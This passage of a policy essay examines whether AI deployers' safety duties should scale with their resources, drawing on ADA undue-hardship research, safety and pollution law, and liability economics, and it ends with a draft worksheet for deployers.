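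If the pattern is real, the hardship defence did not fully protect the firms that most needed it, possibly because of legal uncertainty. A 50-person firm cannot know whether a judge would accept its defence without going to court, which is expensive. Acemoglu and Angrist cite an estimate of over $40,000 to defend an employment lawsuit in the 1990s, more than 130 times the Network's recent $300 median. DeLeire describes a "lottery aspect" to such cases, in which one worker wins and another with identical facts loses. Acemoglu and Angrist roughly estimate that the Act cost 6% to 10% of a disabled worker's weekly pay, with accommodation making up about two-thirds or more and lawsuits the rest.

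### Later work on the employment effect

Several economists have since disputed that the ADA caused the decline. The strongest challenge may be Houtenville and Burkhauser's *Did the Employment of People with Disabilities Decline in the 1990s* (2004). They repeated Acemoglu and Angrist's analysis and obtained the same results. They then counted as disabled only people who reported a work limitation in two consecutive years and were therefore more likely to be covered by the Act. This group's relative employment began to fall in the mid-1980s and jumped in 1992. Houtenville and Burkhauser found little sign of harm from the ADA and suspected that the decline was due to a 1984 law that made disability benefits easier to get.

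Acemoglu and Angrist had tested the benefits explanation themselves. When they left out everyone who received benefits, the 1995 loss shrank from 3.5 weeks to 2.0 for young disabled women, but only from 3.1 to 2.7 for young disabled men. So benefits may explain a good part of the women's decline but not of the men's.

Hotchkiss (2004), in *A Closer Look at the Employment Impact*, offered another explanation. She concluded that disabled people's employment rate had probably fallen because people already out of work began to describe themselves as disabled, not because disabled people left the labour market. Changes in the make-up of the group can also raise its employment rate. The researchers Ari Ne'eman and Nicole Maestas told the 2024 workshop that such changes explained about 42% of a 7.8-point rise between 2019 and 2023.

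Some states passed disability laws before the ADA, and because they did so at different times, those laws offer a different test. DeLeire reports that Kathleen Beegle and Wendy Stock first found lower employment among disabled people in states with such laws. In a later version of their study, the effect on employment disappeared once they allowed for separate trends among disabled people, although relative earnings still fell. Kim and Rhee (2016) used a model of how firms and workers find each other to estimate that the ADA had reduced employment among disabled people by 2.2 points.

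Pistaferri's *Revisiting the Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2024) may explain some of the disagreement. Most earlier researchers counted people as disabled only if a condition limited the work they could do. A wheelchair user who answers telephones for a living might say that their condition does not, and would have gone into the comparison group. Using data from 1984 to 2010, Pistaferri separated people with work-limiting disabilities from people with other disabilities. After the Act, employment fell by about 12 points for the first group and rose by about 12 points for the second, relative to people with no disability.

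His explanation partly depends on cost. He priced the products that the Job Accommodation Network suggests for each condition and found an average of $1,610 for people with work-limiting disabilities and $791 for the others. This is consistent with employers hiring people protected by the Act who are inexpensive to accommodate and avoiding those who are more expensive. But the timing problem that Houtenville and Burkhauser raised still applies, and a comparison over 26 years could pick up many other changes. The Mercatus Center's *Boosting Employment for People with Disabilities* concludes that there is little evidence the ADA had much effect on the overall employment rate, though it may have reduced it at first.

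These researchers could not isolate the effect of the hardship test from the rest of the Act, because it took effect together with the rules on dismissal and pay. But their work identifies a risk that any such duty has to address. Under the ADA, an employer can avoid the cost of accommodation by quietly not hiring a disabled person, so the law may reduce job opportunities for the people it protects. A deployer that stops using its hiring software to avoid an audit still has to review the applications, so whether applicants gain or lose depends on how its staff would judge them compared with the software.

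### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow uses economics to analyse how vague a law should be. Lawmakers decide what a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, requires before anyone acts, while a judge decides afterwards what is required by a *standard*, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed or an undue hardship test.

A rule costs more to write than a standard because lawmakers have to study the conduct in advance. A standard costs more to use because everyone who wants to comply, and every judge who hears a dispute, has to work out what it requires. Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how often people need to know what the law requires. If writing the law costs *F* and each of *N* firms spends *c* to work out what it must do, the total is *F* + *cN*.

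Suppose a rule about auditing hiring programs would cost $3 million to research and write, and each firm could then look up its duty for $500. A standard would cost $200,000 to write, but each firm would need $4,000 of legal advice. The total costs are equal at 800 firms, which is the $2.8 million difference in upfront costs divided by the $3,500 difference in cost per firm.

| Firms that need an answer | Total cost of the standard | Total cost of the rule |
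|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.6 million | $3.05 million |
| 800 | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| 10,000 | $40.2 million | $8 million |

These invented figures don't account for mistakes. A simple rule will demand too much of some firms and too little of others, and a firm that cannot afford advice about a standard will guess what it requires. The price of advice also matters more to small firms, since $4,000 is 0.2% of the 12-person firm's revenue and a trivial sum for the multinational. A standard meant to spare small firms can therefore burden them before they spend anything on safety.

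A standard suits the ADA fairly well. Each request depends on one person's condition and one job, so nobody could list the right answers in advance, and most requests cost too little to need such a list. Kaplow noted that precedent can gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, because each decision answers the question for similar cases. Judging by Porter's counts, this has hardly happened with cost.

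Much AI deployment is common and repetitive. The United States has more than five million businesses with employees, so even the lower end of the Census Bureau's range for AI use implies over 800,000 deployers. Many buy the same products. If 5,000 firms use one hiring program, they all have the same question about whether someone must audit it, and it would be wasteful for each to pay a lawyer to answer it. Other uses are unusual. A hospital that builds its own system to decide which patients a specialist sees first may have no close counterpart, so a rule written for it might serve only that hospital.

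A rule about AI can go out of date quickly, as the Justice Department learned when it postponed its website deadlines partly because it had overestimated the technology. But courts are slow too. Reyazuddin waited more than five years from the county's refusal to the jury's verdict, and Searls waited more than three for her ruling. By the time a court decided whether a deployer should have audited a particular program, the vendor would probably have replaced it several times.

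Drafters can also scale a duty to resources and still let people know its size in advance. Income tax takes more from people who earn more, and a taxpayer can look up the rate. Undue hardship also scales with means, but a judge decides the amount. Spain's limit for employers with fewer than 25 workers shows that a legislature can replace that judgement with a calculation for the firms least able to pay for advice. The case for doing so is stronger for widely sold programs than it was for accommodations, because thousands of deployers need the same answer.

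## Deciding whether safety may depend on what a firm can afford

Scaling a duty to resources is easier to defend for accommodations than for safety. Accommodation law determines how much an employer must spend to include someone, whereas a safety duty determines how much risk other people must bear. Suppose a clinic in a large hospital group and a clinic that barely covers its rent use the same program to suggest drug doses. An overdose would hurt a patient as badly at either one. If the law lets the poorer clinic skip a safety check because it is too expensive, its patients face a greater risk of overdose.

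Refusing an accommodation hurts people too. Searls lost a job offer because she needed an interpreter, and she had no more control over the hospital's budget than a patient has over a clinic's. Since people can be harmed in both cases, how the harm comes about is a better way to distinguish the two kinds of duty. The bookkeeping firm that cannot afford a stairlift did not cause its applicant's disability. The clinic, however, creates a new risk when it starts using the program, keeps whatever money the program saves, and can end the risk by switching it off.

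### Danger under the ADA

The ADA treats danger separately from cost. An employer may insist that a worker not pose a "direct threat", which the Act defines as a significant risk to the health or safety of others that reasonable accommodation cannot eliminate. Under the EEOC's regulations, the employer must consider how long the risk would last, how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and how soon it might happen, but the employer's finances are not a listed factor. Johns Hopkins tried the direct threat defence against Searls alongside its argument about cost.

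Money still matters indirectly, because undue hardship limits the accommodations that an employer must try. Suppose that a machine operator has seizures and that a $90,000 guard would protect the people around him. A large manufacturer would have to buy it, but a small workshop could probably show undue hardship. The ADA would then let the workshop keep him off the machine, so its inability to afford the guard would not put his colleagues at risk. By the same logic, a clinic that cannot afford to check its dosing program should stop using it.

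### Negligence and the careful defendant

Negligence law asks whether a defendant took reasonable care, and it generally ignores how much money the defendant has. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula. A defendant is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the size of the loss. If a $40,000 check would prevent a 2% chance of a $10 million injury, the expected loss is $200,000, so under the formula the defendant should have done the check, regardless of its wealth.

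Courts take a defendant's means into account in one area of law. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tree on an Australian landowner's property. He felled the tree but let it burn, and the fire spread to his neighbours' land. The Privy Council in London held him liable because he could easily have put the fire out with water. But it said that the law should expect less of an occupier with few resources when a hazard arises on his land through no act of his own. The justification for undue hardship is similar, but it does not help a deployer, because the deployer chose to bring in the program.

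American courts also consider wealth when they set punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. Abraham and Jeffries (1989) argued in *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law* that courts should stop doing so, because a defendant's wealth is irrelevant to deterring harmful conduct. Even under the existing rule, wealth affects only the size of the penalty, not how much care a defendant must take.

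### Risk against sacrifice in British law

British safety law reaches a similar result in a different way. Many duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the leading explanation of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when the unsupported side of an underground road gave way. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that prevention had not been reasonably practicable. The Board objected to the cost of propping every road in its mines, but the court considered the risk on this road.

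Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse to make the sacrifice only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer might therefore have to spend £30,000 to remove a risk valued at £20,000, but not £2 million. The burden of proof resembles the one in hardship cases, while the comparison is closer to Posner's but weighted heavily toward safety.

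In 1998, the Court of Appeal decided *R v F Howe & Son (Engineers) Ltd*, a case in which an electric shock had killed a young employee of a small engineering company. It held that a company's size and financial strength cannot affect the degree of care that safety requires, so a small firm cannot do less because £30,000 is a bigger sacrifice for it. The court still cut the company's fines from £48,000 to £15,000, because a company's means do matter in setting its punishment.

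*Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, criticises the British approach, noting that Edwards was a personal-injury claim and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, under which the regulator now prosecutes. These points are a reason to question how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before an employer may refuse it, but accepting them would not make the employer's finances relevant.

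### What an industry can afford

American workplace law considers the ability to pay of a whole industry rather than each firm. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981), which concerned cotton dust, a cause of the lung disease byssinosis. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relied on a study in which 25% of workers had at least a mild form of the disease when the air held 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, and 12.7% did at 200 micrograms. OSHA set the limit for some stages of production at 200 micrograms and estimated that compliance would cost $656.5 million.

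The manufacturers argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between those costs and the benefits. The Court disagreed because Congress had told OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible", and feasible means capable of being done. In the Court's view, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

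OSHA had concluded that the industry could bear the cost, though "some marginal employers may shut down rather than comply". The Court accepted the government's view that a standard is economically feasible if the industry will remain profitable and competitive in the long term. Courts still apply that test. In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected employers' objections to limits on silica dust, according to RT Specialty's *2017 Construction Industry Silica Standards Are Here to Stay*. The court said a rule does not become infeasible "because it threatens the survival of some companies within an industry".

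When Congress wrote the law in 1970, it allowed temporary extensions for employers who could not get staff, equipment or building work in time. Economic hardship could not justify an extension, but small firms could apply for federal loans. A Senate report explained that exemptions would not help all small firms, because many could not invest in safety and survive against competitors "unless all are compelled to do so". If one mill is excused from installing ventilation because it cannot afford it, it can undercut an equally small mill that paid for it.

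Under this approach, workers in a poor industry may still get weaker protection than workers in a rich one who face the same hazard. It would also be awkward to apply to AI. OSHA could study cotton mills together because they share machinery and customers, but banks, farms and nursing homes all use hiring software, and a regulator would first have to decide which of them to treat as one industry.

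### A minimum for every quarry

Water pollution law combines a fixed minimum with a second stage that scales with what firms can afford. Under the 1972 law that the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted in *Environmental Protection Agency v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980), Congress set two deadlines for factories, mines and quarries. By 1977 each had to match the best practicable technology then available. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defined this as the average of the best existing performers in each part of an industry, and it had to weigh the total cost of the technology against the pollution it would prevent. By 1987 most had to meet a stricter limit, based on the best available technology that was economically achievable.

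An owner who could not afford the stricter limit could ask for a variance, but had to show that he was using as much technology as his finances allowed and making reasonable further progress towards ending the pollution. The law had no such provision for the 1977 minimum. Coal and quarry companies argued that the EPA had to consider their finances there too, and a federal appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. The EPA had already decided that the minimum was worth its cost. Letting a quarry fall below it because its owner was short of money would bring back practices the EPA had rejected. The EPA would adjust the minimum for a plant whose equipment or process was fundamentally different from those it had studied. So a quarry might qualify for an adjustment if unusual conditions made compliance several times more expensive than elsewhere, but not if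 it faced the normal cost and could not afford it.

Congress knew that plants would close. A government report had estimated 200 to 300 closures from the first limits. Senator Gaylord Nelson warned that powerful interests would use economic variances to win exemptions "on the flimsiest of pretenses", and proposed loans to small businesses instead. Congress also let the EPA investigate companies that blamed pollution rules for lay-offs, partly because some might use the rules as an excuse for changes they had already planned.

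AI regulators would benefit from distinguishing unusually high costs from ordinary costs that a firm cannot afford. A hospital that builds its own triage system may face an audit ten times as expensive as the audit of a standard product, and that difference helps a regulator judge whether the audit is worthwhile. The fact that a clinic is overdrawn and cannot pay for an ordinary audit does not help with that judgment.

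### Data security rules that scale

Some protective rules do vary with the size of whoever has to follow them. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers electronic patient records held by American health insurers and most doctors and hospitals. Its flexibility clause makes each organisation consider four things when it chooses security measures:

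- its "size, complexity, and capabilities";
- its technical infrastructure, including its existing hardware and software;
- the "costs of security measures";
- the "probability and criticality of potential risks" to the records.

The first and third of these resemble the factors for undue hardship, but the clause has limits. Under the rule the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2003, every organisation must analyse its risks and name someone responsible for security. Other measures, such as encrypting stored records, are "addressable". An organisation may leave one out only if it documents why the measure is not reasonable and appropriate for it, and it must adopt an equivalent alternative where that would be reasonable. The Department said at the time that cost did not excuse anyone from providing adequate security. In January 2025 it proposed removing the distinction between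 required and addressable measures, partly because some organisations had been treating addressable ones as optional.

The clause gives little protection to an organisation that has done nothing, as Phoenix Cardiac Surgery, a small doctors' practice in Arizona, found out. The practice had posted patients' clinical and surgical appointments on an internet calendar that anyone could see. The Department's investigators found that it had not analysed its risks or named a security official. In 2012 it agreed to pay $100,000 and follow a corrective plan. The head of the Department's civil rights office said he expected full compliance whatever the size of the organisation. Because the practice settled, no judge considered what the flexibility clause would have excused. But its main failures were cheap to avoid, so a lack of money would hardly have explained them.

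The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses that banking regulators do not supervise, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. It requires a security programme "appropriate to your size and complexity", the nature of the business and the sensitivity of the customer information. A business with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers does not need a written risk assessment, regular penetration tests, a written plan for responding to incidents or a yearly report to its board. It still has to encrypt customer information and restrict access to it.

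That cutoff depends on how many people a failure could hurt, not on the firm's revenue. A similar cutoff for hiring software would exempt a 12-person print shop that ranks 60 applicants a year, but not a 12-person recruitment agency that screens 50,000.

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is looser still. It requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, "the costs of implementation" and the nature and purposes of the processing. It does not mention the organisation's size or finances, so its text is closer to *Edwards* than to the undue hardship tests.

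These rules give only limited support for scaling safety to wealth, because in data security an organisation's size often reflects its risk. A two-doctor practice with five computers has fewer records to lose and fewer ways for an intruder to get in, so it can reach the same level of protection with less equipment. This reasoning doesn't apply to the dosing program, because one wrong dose is as dangerous in a small clinic as in a large one. Only "capabilities" and "costs" clearly let an organisation's means affect how well it protects people, and HIPAA makes some measures compulsory regardless of means.

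### Firms too poor to pay for the harm

A uniform duty has its own weakness when it is enforced only through lawsuits. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. They therefore have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up risky activities.

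In Shavell's model, *x* is what an injurer spends on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *l* is the loss. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*l*. An injurer who must pay for any accident he causes, but whose assets *y* are less than *l*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so the poorer he is, the less he spends on care.

The problem is milder under negligence, because taking proper care removes a defendant's liability altogether. Under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, care only makes a payment less likely. A negligence rule can therefore induce proper care from some injurers who could not pay in full, though not from the poorest.

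Suppose a clinic's dosing program has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million injury if nobody checks it. A basic check costs $12,000 and cuts the chance to 1%. A full check costs $40,000 and cuts it to 0.5%. The clinic has $1 million in assets and no insurance.

| Clinic's choice | Yearly cost to clinic and patients together | Clinic's own expected cost if the law requires the full check | Clinic's own expected cost if the law requires only the basic check |
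|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $200,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Basic check | $112,000 | $22,000 | $12,000 |
| Full check | $90,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The full check is best for everyone together. But if the law requires it, the clinic does best financially by making no check and risking bankruptcy. It has no reason to pay for the basic check, which would not protect it from liability. The clinic would choose the full check if its assets exceeded $2.8 million, or $5.6 million under strict liability.

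Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, showed that requiring less care of a poor injurer can lead it to take more, as the last column illustrates. If the law accepts the basic check from this clinic, the clinic can avoid all liability by spending $12,000, so it does the check and the chance of an injury falls from 2% to 1%. This result doesn't rely on fairness towards the poor, and it is the strongest argument for a resource-scaled safety duty.

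Ganuza and Gomez's case for holding firms with few assets to a lower standard depends on conditions that many deployers would not meet. They concede that their rule fails if a firm can change its assets, since a company could put its risky work into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. The rule also assumes that the law acts only after harm, by taking money. If a regulator can forbid a clinic to use an AI program until it has made the full check, the clinic cannot skip the check and rely on bankruptcy to limit what it pays for harm. Lowering the standard would then reduce safety with no benefit in return.

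The model also assumes that the activity should continue. Suppose the program saves the clinic $60,000 a year. With the basic check, the clinic gains $48,000, but the clinic and its patients together lose $52,000. The lower standard makes the clinic safer than it would otherwise have been, but it also lets the clinic keep using the program when the total costs exceed the benefits.

Shavell considered several remedies, and none works in every case. One is compulsory insurance, which makes a firm pay in advance for the harm it might do. If the insurer could see which checks the clinic made, it would charge the clinic about $50,000 a year for coverage with the full check. The premium and the check together would cost $90,000 a year, so the clinic would give up a program that saves only $60,000. But if the insurer cannot see the checks, a fully insured clinic has no financial reason to make any,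 so insurers would need some way to inspect how deployers use AI.

Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that this may exclude poorer parties who should take part. His earlier paper gave the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 and a worst case of several million. Requiring firms to own $2 million would exclude some that could pay the expected cost and would run the plant reasonably well. Making parent companies liable reduces the incentive to use subsidiaries with few assets. Direct regulation works if the regulator knows what to require.

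Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, found that poor injurers generally take too little care when care takes effort, but may take too much or too little when it costs money. A victim can no longer collect money already spent on care, which makes care cheaper for someone who may go bankrupt. The effect would be small for the clinic, since the full check would use only 4% of its assets.

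### Whether rich firms should do more

*Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?* (Arlen, 1992) makes a separate argument about people who dislike risk and value each extra dollar less as they get richer. As a FindLaw chapter on tort damages explains it, a dollar spent on care hurts a rich person less, so the rich should take more care if the aim is to maximise total welfare. Courts could bring this about by making them pay higher damages.

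Arlen herself doubted that courts should do this, because it would discourage people from building wealth and be costly to administer. Other economists replied that taxes redistribute money better than accident law does. Miceli and Segerson argued in an earlier article that her result holds under negligence but not under strict liability.

The argument is harder still to apply to companies. A company does not enjoy its money, and its shareholders may include pensioners poorer than the people its software affects. FindLaw's chapter warns against assuming that models of individual behaviour hold for corporations. A multinational usually should do more than a small firm because it affects more people and can spread the cost of a check over all of them. An ordinary comparison of cost with risk already includes both reasons, without considering the firm's wealth.

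### Which harms can bear scaling

Scaling obligations to a firm's resources is easiest to accept where someone can find and correct a mistake before it does much harm. If the print shop's hiring program ranks a good applicant last, an employee who reads all 60 applications can still invite her to an interview. Reading them may take a day, and it can reasonably replace a $30,000 audit. The recruitment agency cannot read 50,000 applications, so it would still need the audit.

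Even correctable errors can add up across firms. If 5,000 small firms use the same program and it misjudges one kind of applicant, those applicants may be rejected everywhere they apply, although each firm's part in the harm looks trivial. Each firm might have a valid hardship claim, and the combined result would still be bad. Splitting a $30,000 audit equally would cost each firm $6, so a regulator should ask whether firms could share safeguards before excusing any of them.

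Risks of death, serious injury and wrongful detention need a minimum standard that applies whatever a firm can afford, because no later correction restores what the victim lost. So do risks of harm much larger than the firm's assets, since neither a lawsuit nor a fine will make such a firm careful. For these risks, the law on quarries is a better model than the ADA. Every deployer would have to meet the minimum or stop using the system, and its means would affect only what it must do beyond that. The minimum should also include cheap measures, such as keeping records of what a system decided, even where the possible harm is modest. The Arizona practice, for example, could have named a security official for almost nothing.

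A minimum safety requirement can also do harm. If a rural clinic has no specialist, a partly checked program may give its patients safer doses than a tired doctor working alone, and forcing the clinic to stop using it could leave them worse off. That is a reason to compare evidence on how patients fare with the program and with whatever would replace it. If the clinic can't afford the check, someone else has a reason to help pay for it, as Congress did when it offered loans to small mills and quarries.

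## Drafting a resource-scaled duty for AI deployers

Several writers on AI policy want obligations that rise with an organisation's means, but none seems to have proposed applying the undue hardship test to AI safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes well-designed regulation as proportionate, meaning that obligations match the risk and organisations have the resources to comply. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators can expect more where the possible harm is greater and where the responsible organisation is richer. Neither offers a way to calculate how much more. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and Aguirre, 2026) points out that regulators don't even have a method for deciding when it is proportionate to demand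 a test of an AI model.

The nearest proposal concerns discrimination. Under American civil rights law, an employer or lender whose selection method disadvantages a protected group can lose a lawsuit if a less discriminatory method would have served it as well. Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that firms should have to look for such methods themselves. Every firm would need processes for collecting demographic data, testing for unequal results, searching for alternatives and deciding when to adopt one. The law would presume that a firm without these processes had failed in its duty. Beyond this minimum, a firm would have to take "reasonable steps", and how much it had to spend would depend partly on its resources and the severity of the disparity. The proposal gives no figures.

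The draft below is assembled from existing laws, most of them laws on disability, pollution or data security.

| Clause | Draft wording | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Before committing to an AI system that will influence decisions that could seriously harm people, a deployer must complete the worksheet. It must do so again every year, and after a major change or a serious incident. | Britain's duty to anticipate disabled people's needs |
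| Floor | Every deployer must name a responsible person, keep the system's records for six months, tell affected people that it uses the system, and be able to overrule it and switch it off. If the use could kill someone, the deployer must also complete the regulator's minimum checks or stop. | EU AI Act; U.S. water pollution law |
| Measures | For each common use, the regulator publishes a list of worthwhile measures, with the most useful first. | HIPAA's security measures |
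| Resources | The deployer counts the revenue of its whole corporate group and of any company that chose the system for it. | ADA factors on a facility and its parent |
| Net cost | The deployer subtracts subsidies and shared costs, and any cost it could have avoided by asking before it bought the system. | EEOC regulation; Canada's VIA Rail ruling |
| Proof | The deployer must prove the cost and its own resources. | ADA |
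| Written reasons | The head of the organisation signs the reasons for declining any listed measure. | ADA rules for public bodies |
| Next-best measure | A deployer that may decline one measure must take the most useful one it can afford. | ADA rules on communication with customers |
| Review | Permission to decline a measure ends after 12 months, or sooner if revenue grows by a quarter. | Variances in U.S. water pollution law |
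| Enforcement | The regulator for the deployer's sector checks a sample of worksheets, hears complaints and may order a deployer to stop using a system. | HIPAA |

### The worksheet

The deployer fills in one worksheet for each system:

1. Decide how bad the worst realistic harm is, and choose the ceiling for it. The ceiling is 1% for serious harm that someone can repair, such as wrongly rejecting a job applicant, and 5% if someone could die.
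2. Take the first measure on the regulator's list for this use.
3. Work out its net yearly cost.
4. Divide this by the yearly revenue of the organisation, or by its budget if it is a public body or charity. The result is the cost share.
5. If the cost share is at or below the ceiling, take the measure. If it is above, write down why and move to the next measure on the list.

A deployer with revenue *R* must take a measure that costs *c* a year if *c*/*R* ≤ *k*, where *k* is 1% or 5%. Both ceilings are invented for illustration, and no court has set such figures. The hardship rulings against large employers show only that the threshold is above roughly 0.01% of revenue.

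Dividing the cost by the ceiling gives the revenue at which a measure becomes compulsory. A $30,000 audit becomes compulsory at $3 million under the 1% ceiling and at $600,000 under the 5% ceiling. The 12-person firm with revenue of $2 million could therefore decline the audit for its hiring program under the 1% ceiling.

A multinational with $20 billion in revenue would have a ceiling of $200 million, which hardly any measure would reach. The worksheet therefore does not stop a regulator from demanding pointless measures of rich firms, and the list has to do that instead. The regulator should compare costs with benefits once, when it decides what goes on the list, and each deployer should then compare costs only with its own means. This splits the question on which Posner and the EEOC disagreed into two stages.

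The regulator should also state the scale at which each measure is worth its cost. For example, it might list an audit only for programs that rank more than 5,000 people a year. A large company that ranks 60 would then not have to buy one, even if it could easily afford to.

The simple version of the worksheet applies the ceiling to each measure separately, so ten measures at 0.9% each would take 9% of a small firm's revenue. Drafters could instead apply the ceiling to the combined cost of all measures for one system. They could also apply it across all of a firm's systems, but then a firm could use up its allowance on its first two systems and run the next three with only the floor. A ceiling for each system seems better, because a deployer that finds the total cost too high can give up a system.

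### Starting without a request

An AI duty triggered only by requests, as under the ADA, would seldom apply, because the people affected rarely know which safety measure a deployer left out. A regulator could start the process itself by calling in deployers, but it would first have to find them.

In British equality law, by contrast, the duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people is anticipatory in some settings, as *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) explains. A shop, for example, must consider wheelchair users before one arrives. An AI duty of this kind would apply even to deployers that nobody has complained about. It would also create more paperwork, because every covered deployer must complete the worksheet. The draft limits this by covering only systems that influence decisions that could seriously harm someone, so a florist who uses a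 chatbot to write newsletters would not have to complete it.

The deployer has to complete the worksheet before it commits to a system because it can still walk away at that point. Montgomery County lost that option when it bought its call-centre software before asking about blind staff.

Deciding when to repeat the worksheet is harder. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that compliance duties should grow with how far an organisation modifies a model, as well as with the likely harm. A deployer that only rewords its instructions to a bought model modifies it lightly and could wait for its yearly worksheet, but one that trains the model further on its own data modifies it heavily and should complete a new worksheet at once. Vendors also update their products, sometimes every few weeks, and requiring a new worksheet each time would be excessive. Vendors could instead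 be required to tell customers when an update noticeably changes the results, and that notice would trigger a new worksheet.

### The floor and the list

The EU's AI Act already sets a floor for deployers of high-risk systems. According to Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, they must follow the provider's instructions, train staff, arrange human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it proves dangerous. Most of these duties cost little, but the cost of human oversight rises with the number of decisions. The draft floor therefore requires only that someone can overrule the system and switch it off, and leaves fuller review to the list.

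Drafters will face pressure to set the floor both higher and lower. A high floor is easy to enforce and protects people well, but it works like a fixed rule, and small firms may have to give up systems that were doing more good than harm. With a low floor, many firms will do only the minimum, as some health organisations did when they treated HIPAA's addressable measures as optional. A reasonable test is to include a measure in the floor if nearly every deployer can afford it, or if leaving it out could lead to a death.

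Above the floor, a vague requirement to take "reasonable measures" would be expensive for firms to interpret, and thousands of them use the same few products. If the regulator lists the measures instead, it does the research once for all of them. It will make mistakes, given the lack of method that Mougan and colleagues describe, and it will have to revise the list often. Black and colleagues suggest that it could draw on independent research into which practices work, and on what firms in an industry already spend, which exposes those that do much less than their competitors.

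A standard list of measures can't cover every case. A hospital that builds its own triage system should be able to propose its own measures for the regulator to approve, and so should any firm that thinks it has found something better than a listed measure.

### Counting resources

A drafter could count the resources of the unit that uses the system, the company that owns the unit, or the whole corporate group. The group is the safest choice, because counting only the unit's resources invites the manoeuvres that Judge Diaz refused to accept, and counting only the company's invites the use of subsidiaries with no assets.

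Counting only the resources of a deployer's corporate group misses some cases. Suppose a restaurant with nine staff holds a franchise from a national chain that makes all its restaurants use one hiring program. The chain doesn't own the restaurant, so the two aren't in the same corporate group, yet the chain picked the program and probably negotiated the price. The draft therefore also counts the resources of "any company that chose the system". The chain would object that it does not employ the applicants. It could avoid having its resources counted by letting each restaurant choose its own program.

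Revenue is hard to manipulate, but a ceiling based on it is harsh on low-margin industries. For a grocery wholesaler and a law firm that each bring in $40 million a year, the 1% ceiling is $400,000. That is the wholesaler's entire profit if its margin is 1%, but about 3% of the law firm's profit if its margin is 30%. Drafters could instead subtract the cost of goods bought for resale before applying the 1%. If the wholesaler pays $34 million for its stock, its ceiling falls to $60,000, while the law firm's stays at $400,000. Revenue minus these costs is harder to shrink than profit because the owner's pay does not affect it.

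### Counting net cost

Subsidies, tax credits and the shares other firms pay reduce the net cost, much as they do under the EEOC's regulation. Black and colleagues add two rules that would fit a safety duty. A firm should make any investment that pays for itself, such as collecting better data that also improves its decisions. It also may not claim hardship based on sunk costs, meaning money already spent on a system it would never have adopted had it considered discrimination at the start.

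The draft extends the second rule to costs that rose because the deployer waited. If audit access would have cost $5,000 as part of the original contract and costs $40,000 now, the deployer enters $5,000. The earlier price will often be hard to determine, so the regulator could use what similar customers paid.

A one-off cost has to be spread over the system's life, which can be short. A $20,000 check counts as $5,000 a year if the firm keeps the system for four years, but as the full $20,000 if the vendor replaces the model after one. Assuming a long life lowers the annual cost, which makes more measures compulsory, and some firms would pay for checks on systems that no longer exist. The length of the vendor's contract is a fair default for the system's life.

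The duty could also take into account the money a system saves. A firm that saves $60,000 a year with a program could pay for a $30,000 check and still be better off. Undue hardship tests have no close equivalent, because employers do not usually profit from the accommodations they refuse. The argument for counting savings is strong in principle, since the firm's gain comes from the same use that puts other people at risk. But a firm can easily understate its savings, and nobody outside can check them. One compromise leaves savings off the worksheet but lets the regulator use any figure the firm has given its board, its bank or its investors.

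### Proof and written reasons

In lawsuits over biased algorithms, claimants usually have less money, expertise and knowledge of the system than the company they are suing, yet they bear the burden of proof. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) calls this the "resource-information asymmetry". Read literally, the law requires claimants to train a model that performs as well as the company's and discriminates less.

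The case of Upstart, an American lending company, suggests how hard that is. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor study its model. As Black and colleagues recount, the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones, and then identified several less discriminatory models that performed about as well. This took most of two years even with the company's cooperation, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. The company declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying that it would make its models unacceptably less accurate. Rejected borrowers with no access to the model could not have done this analysis.

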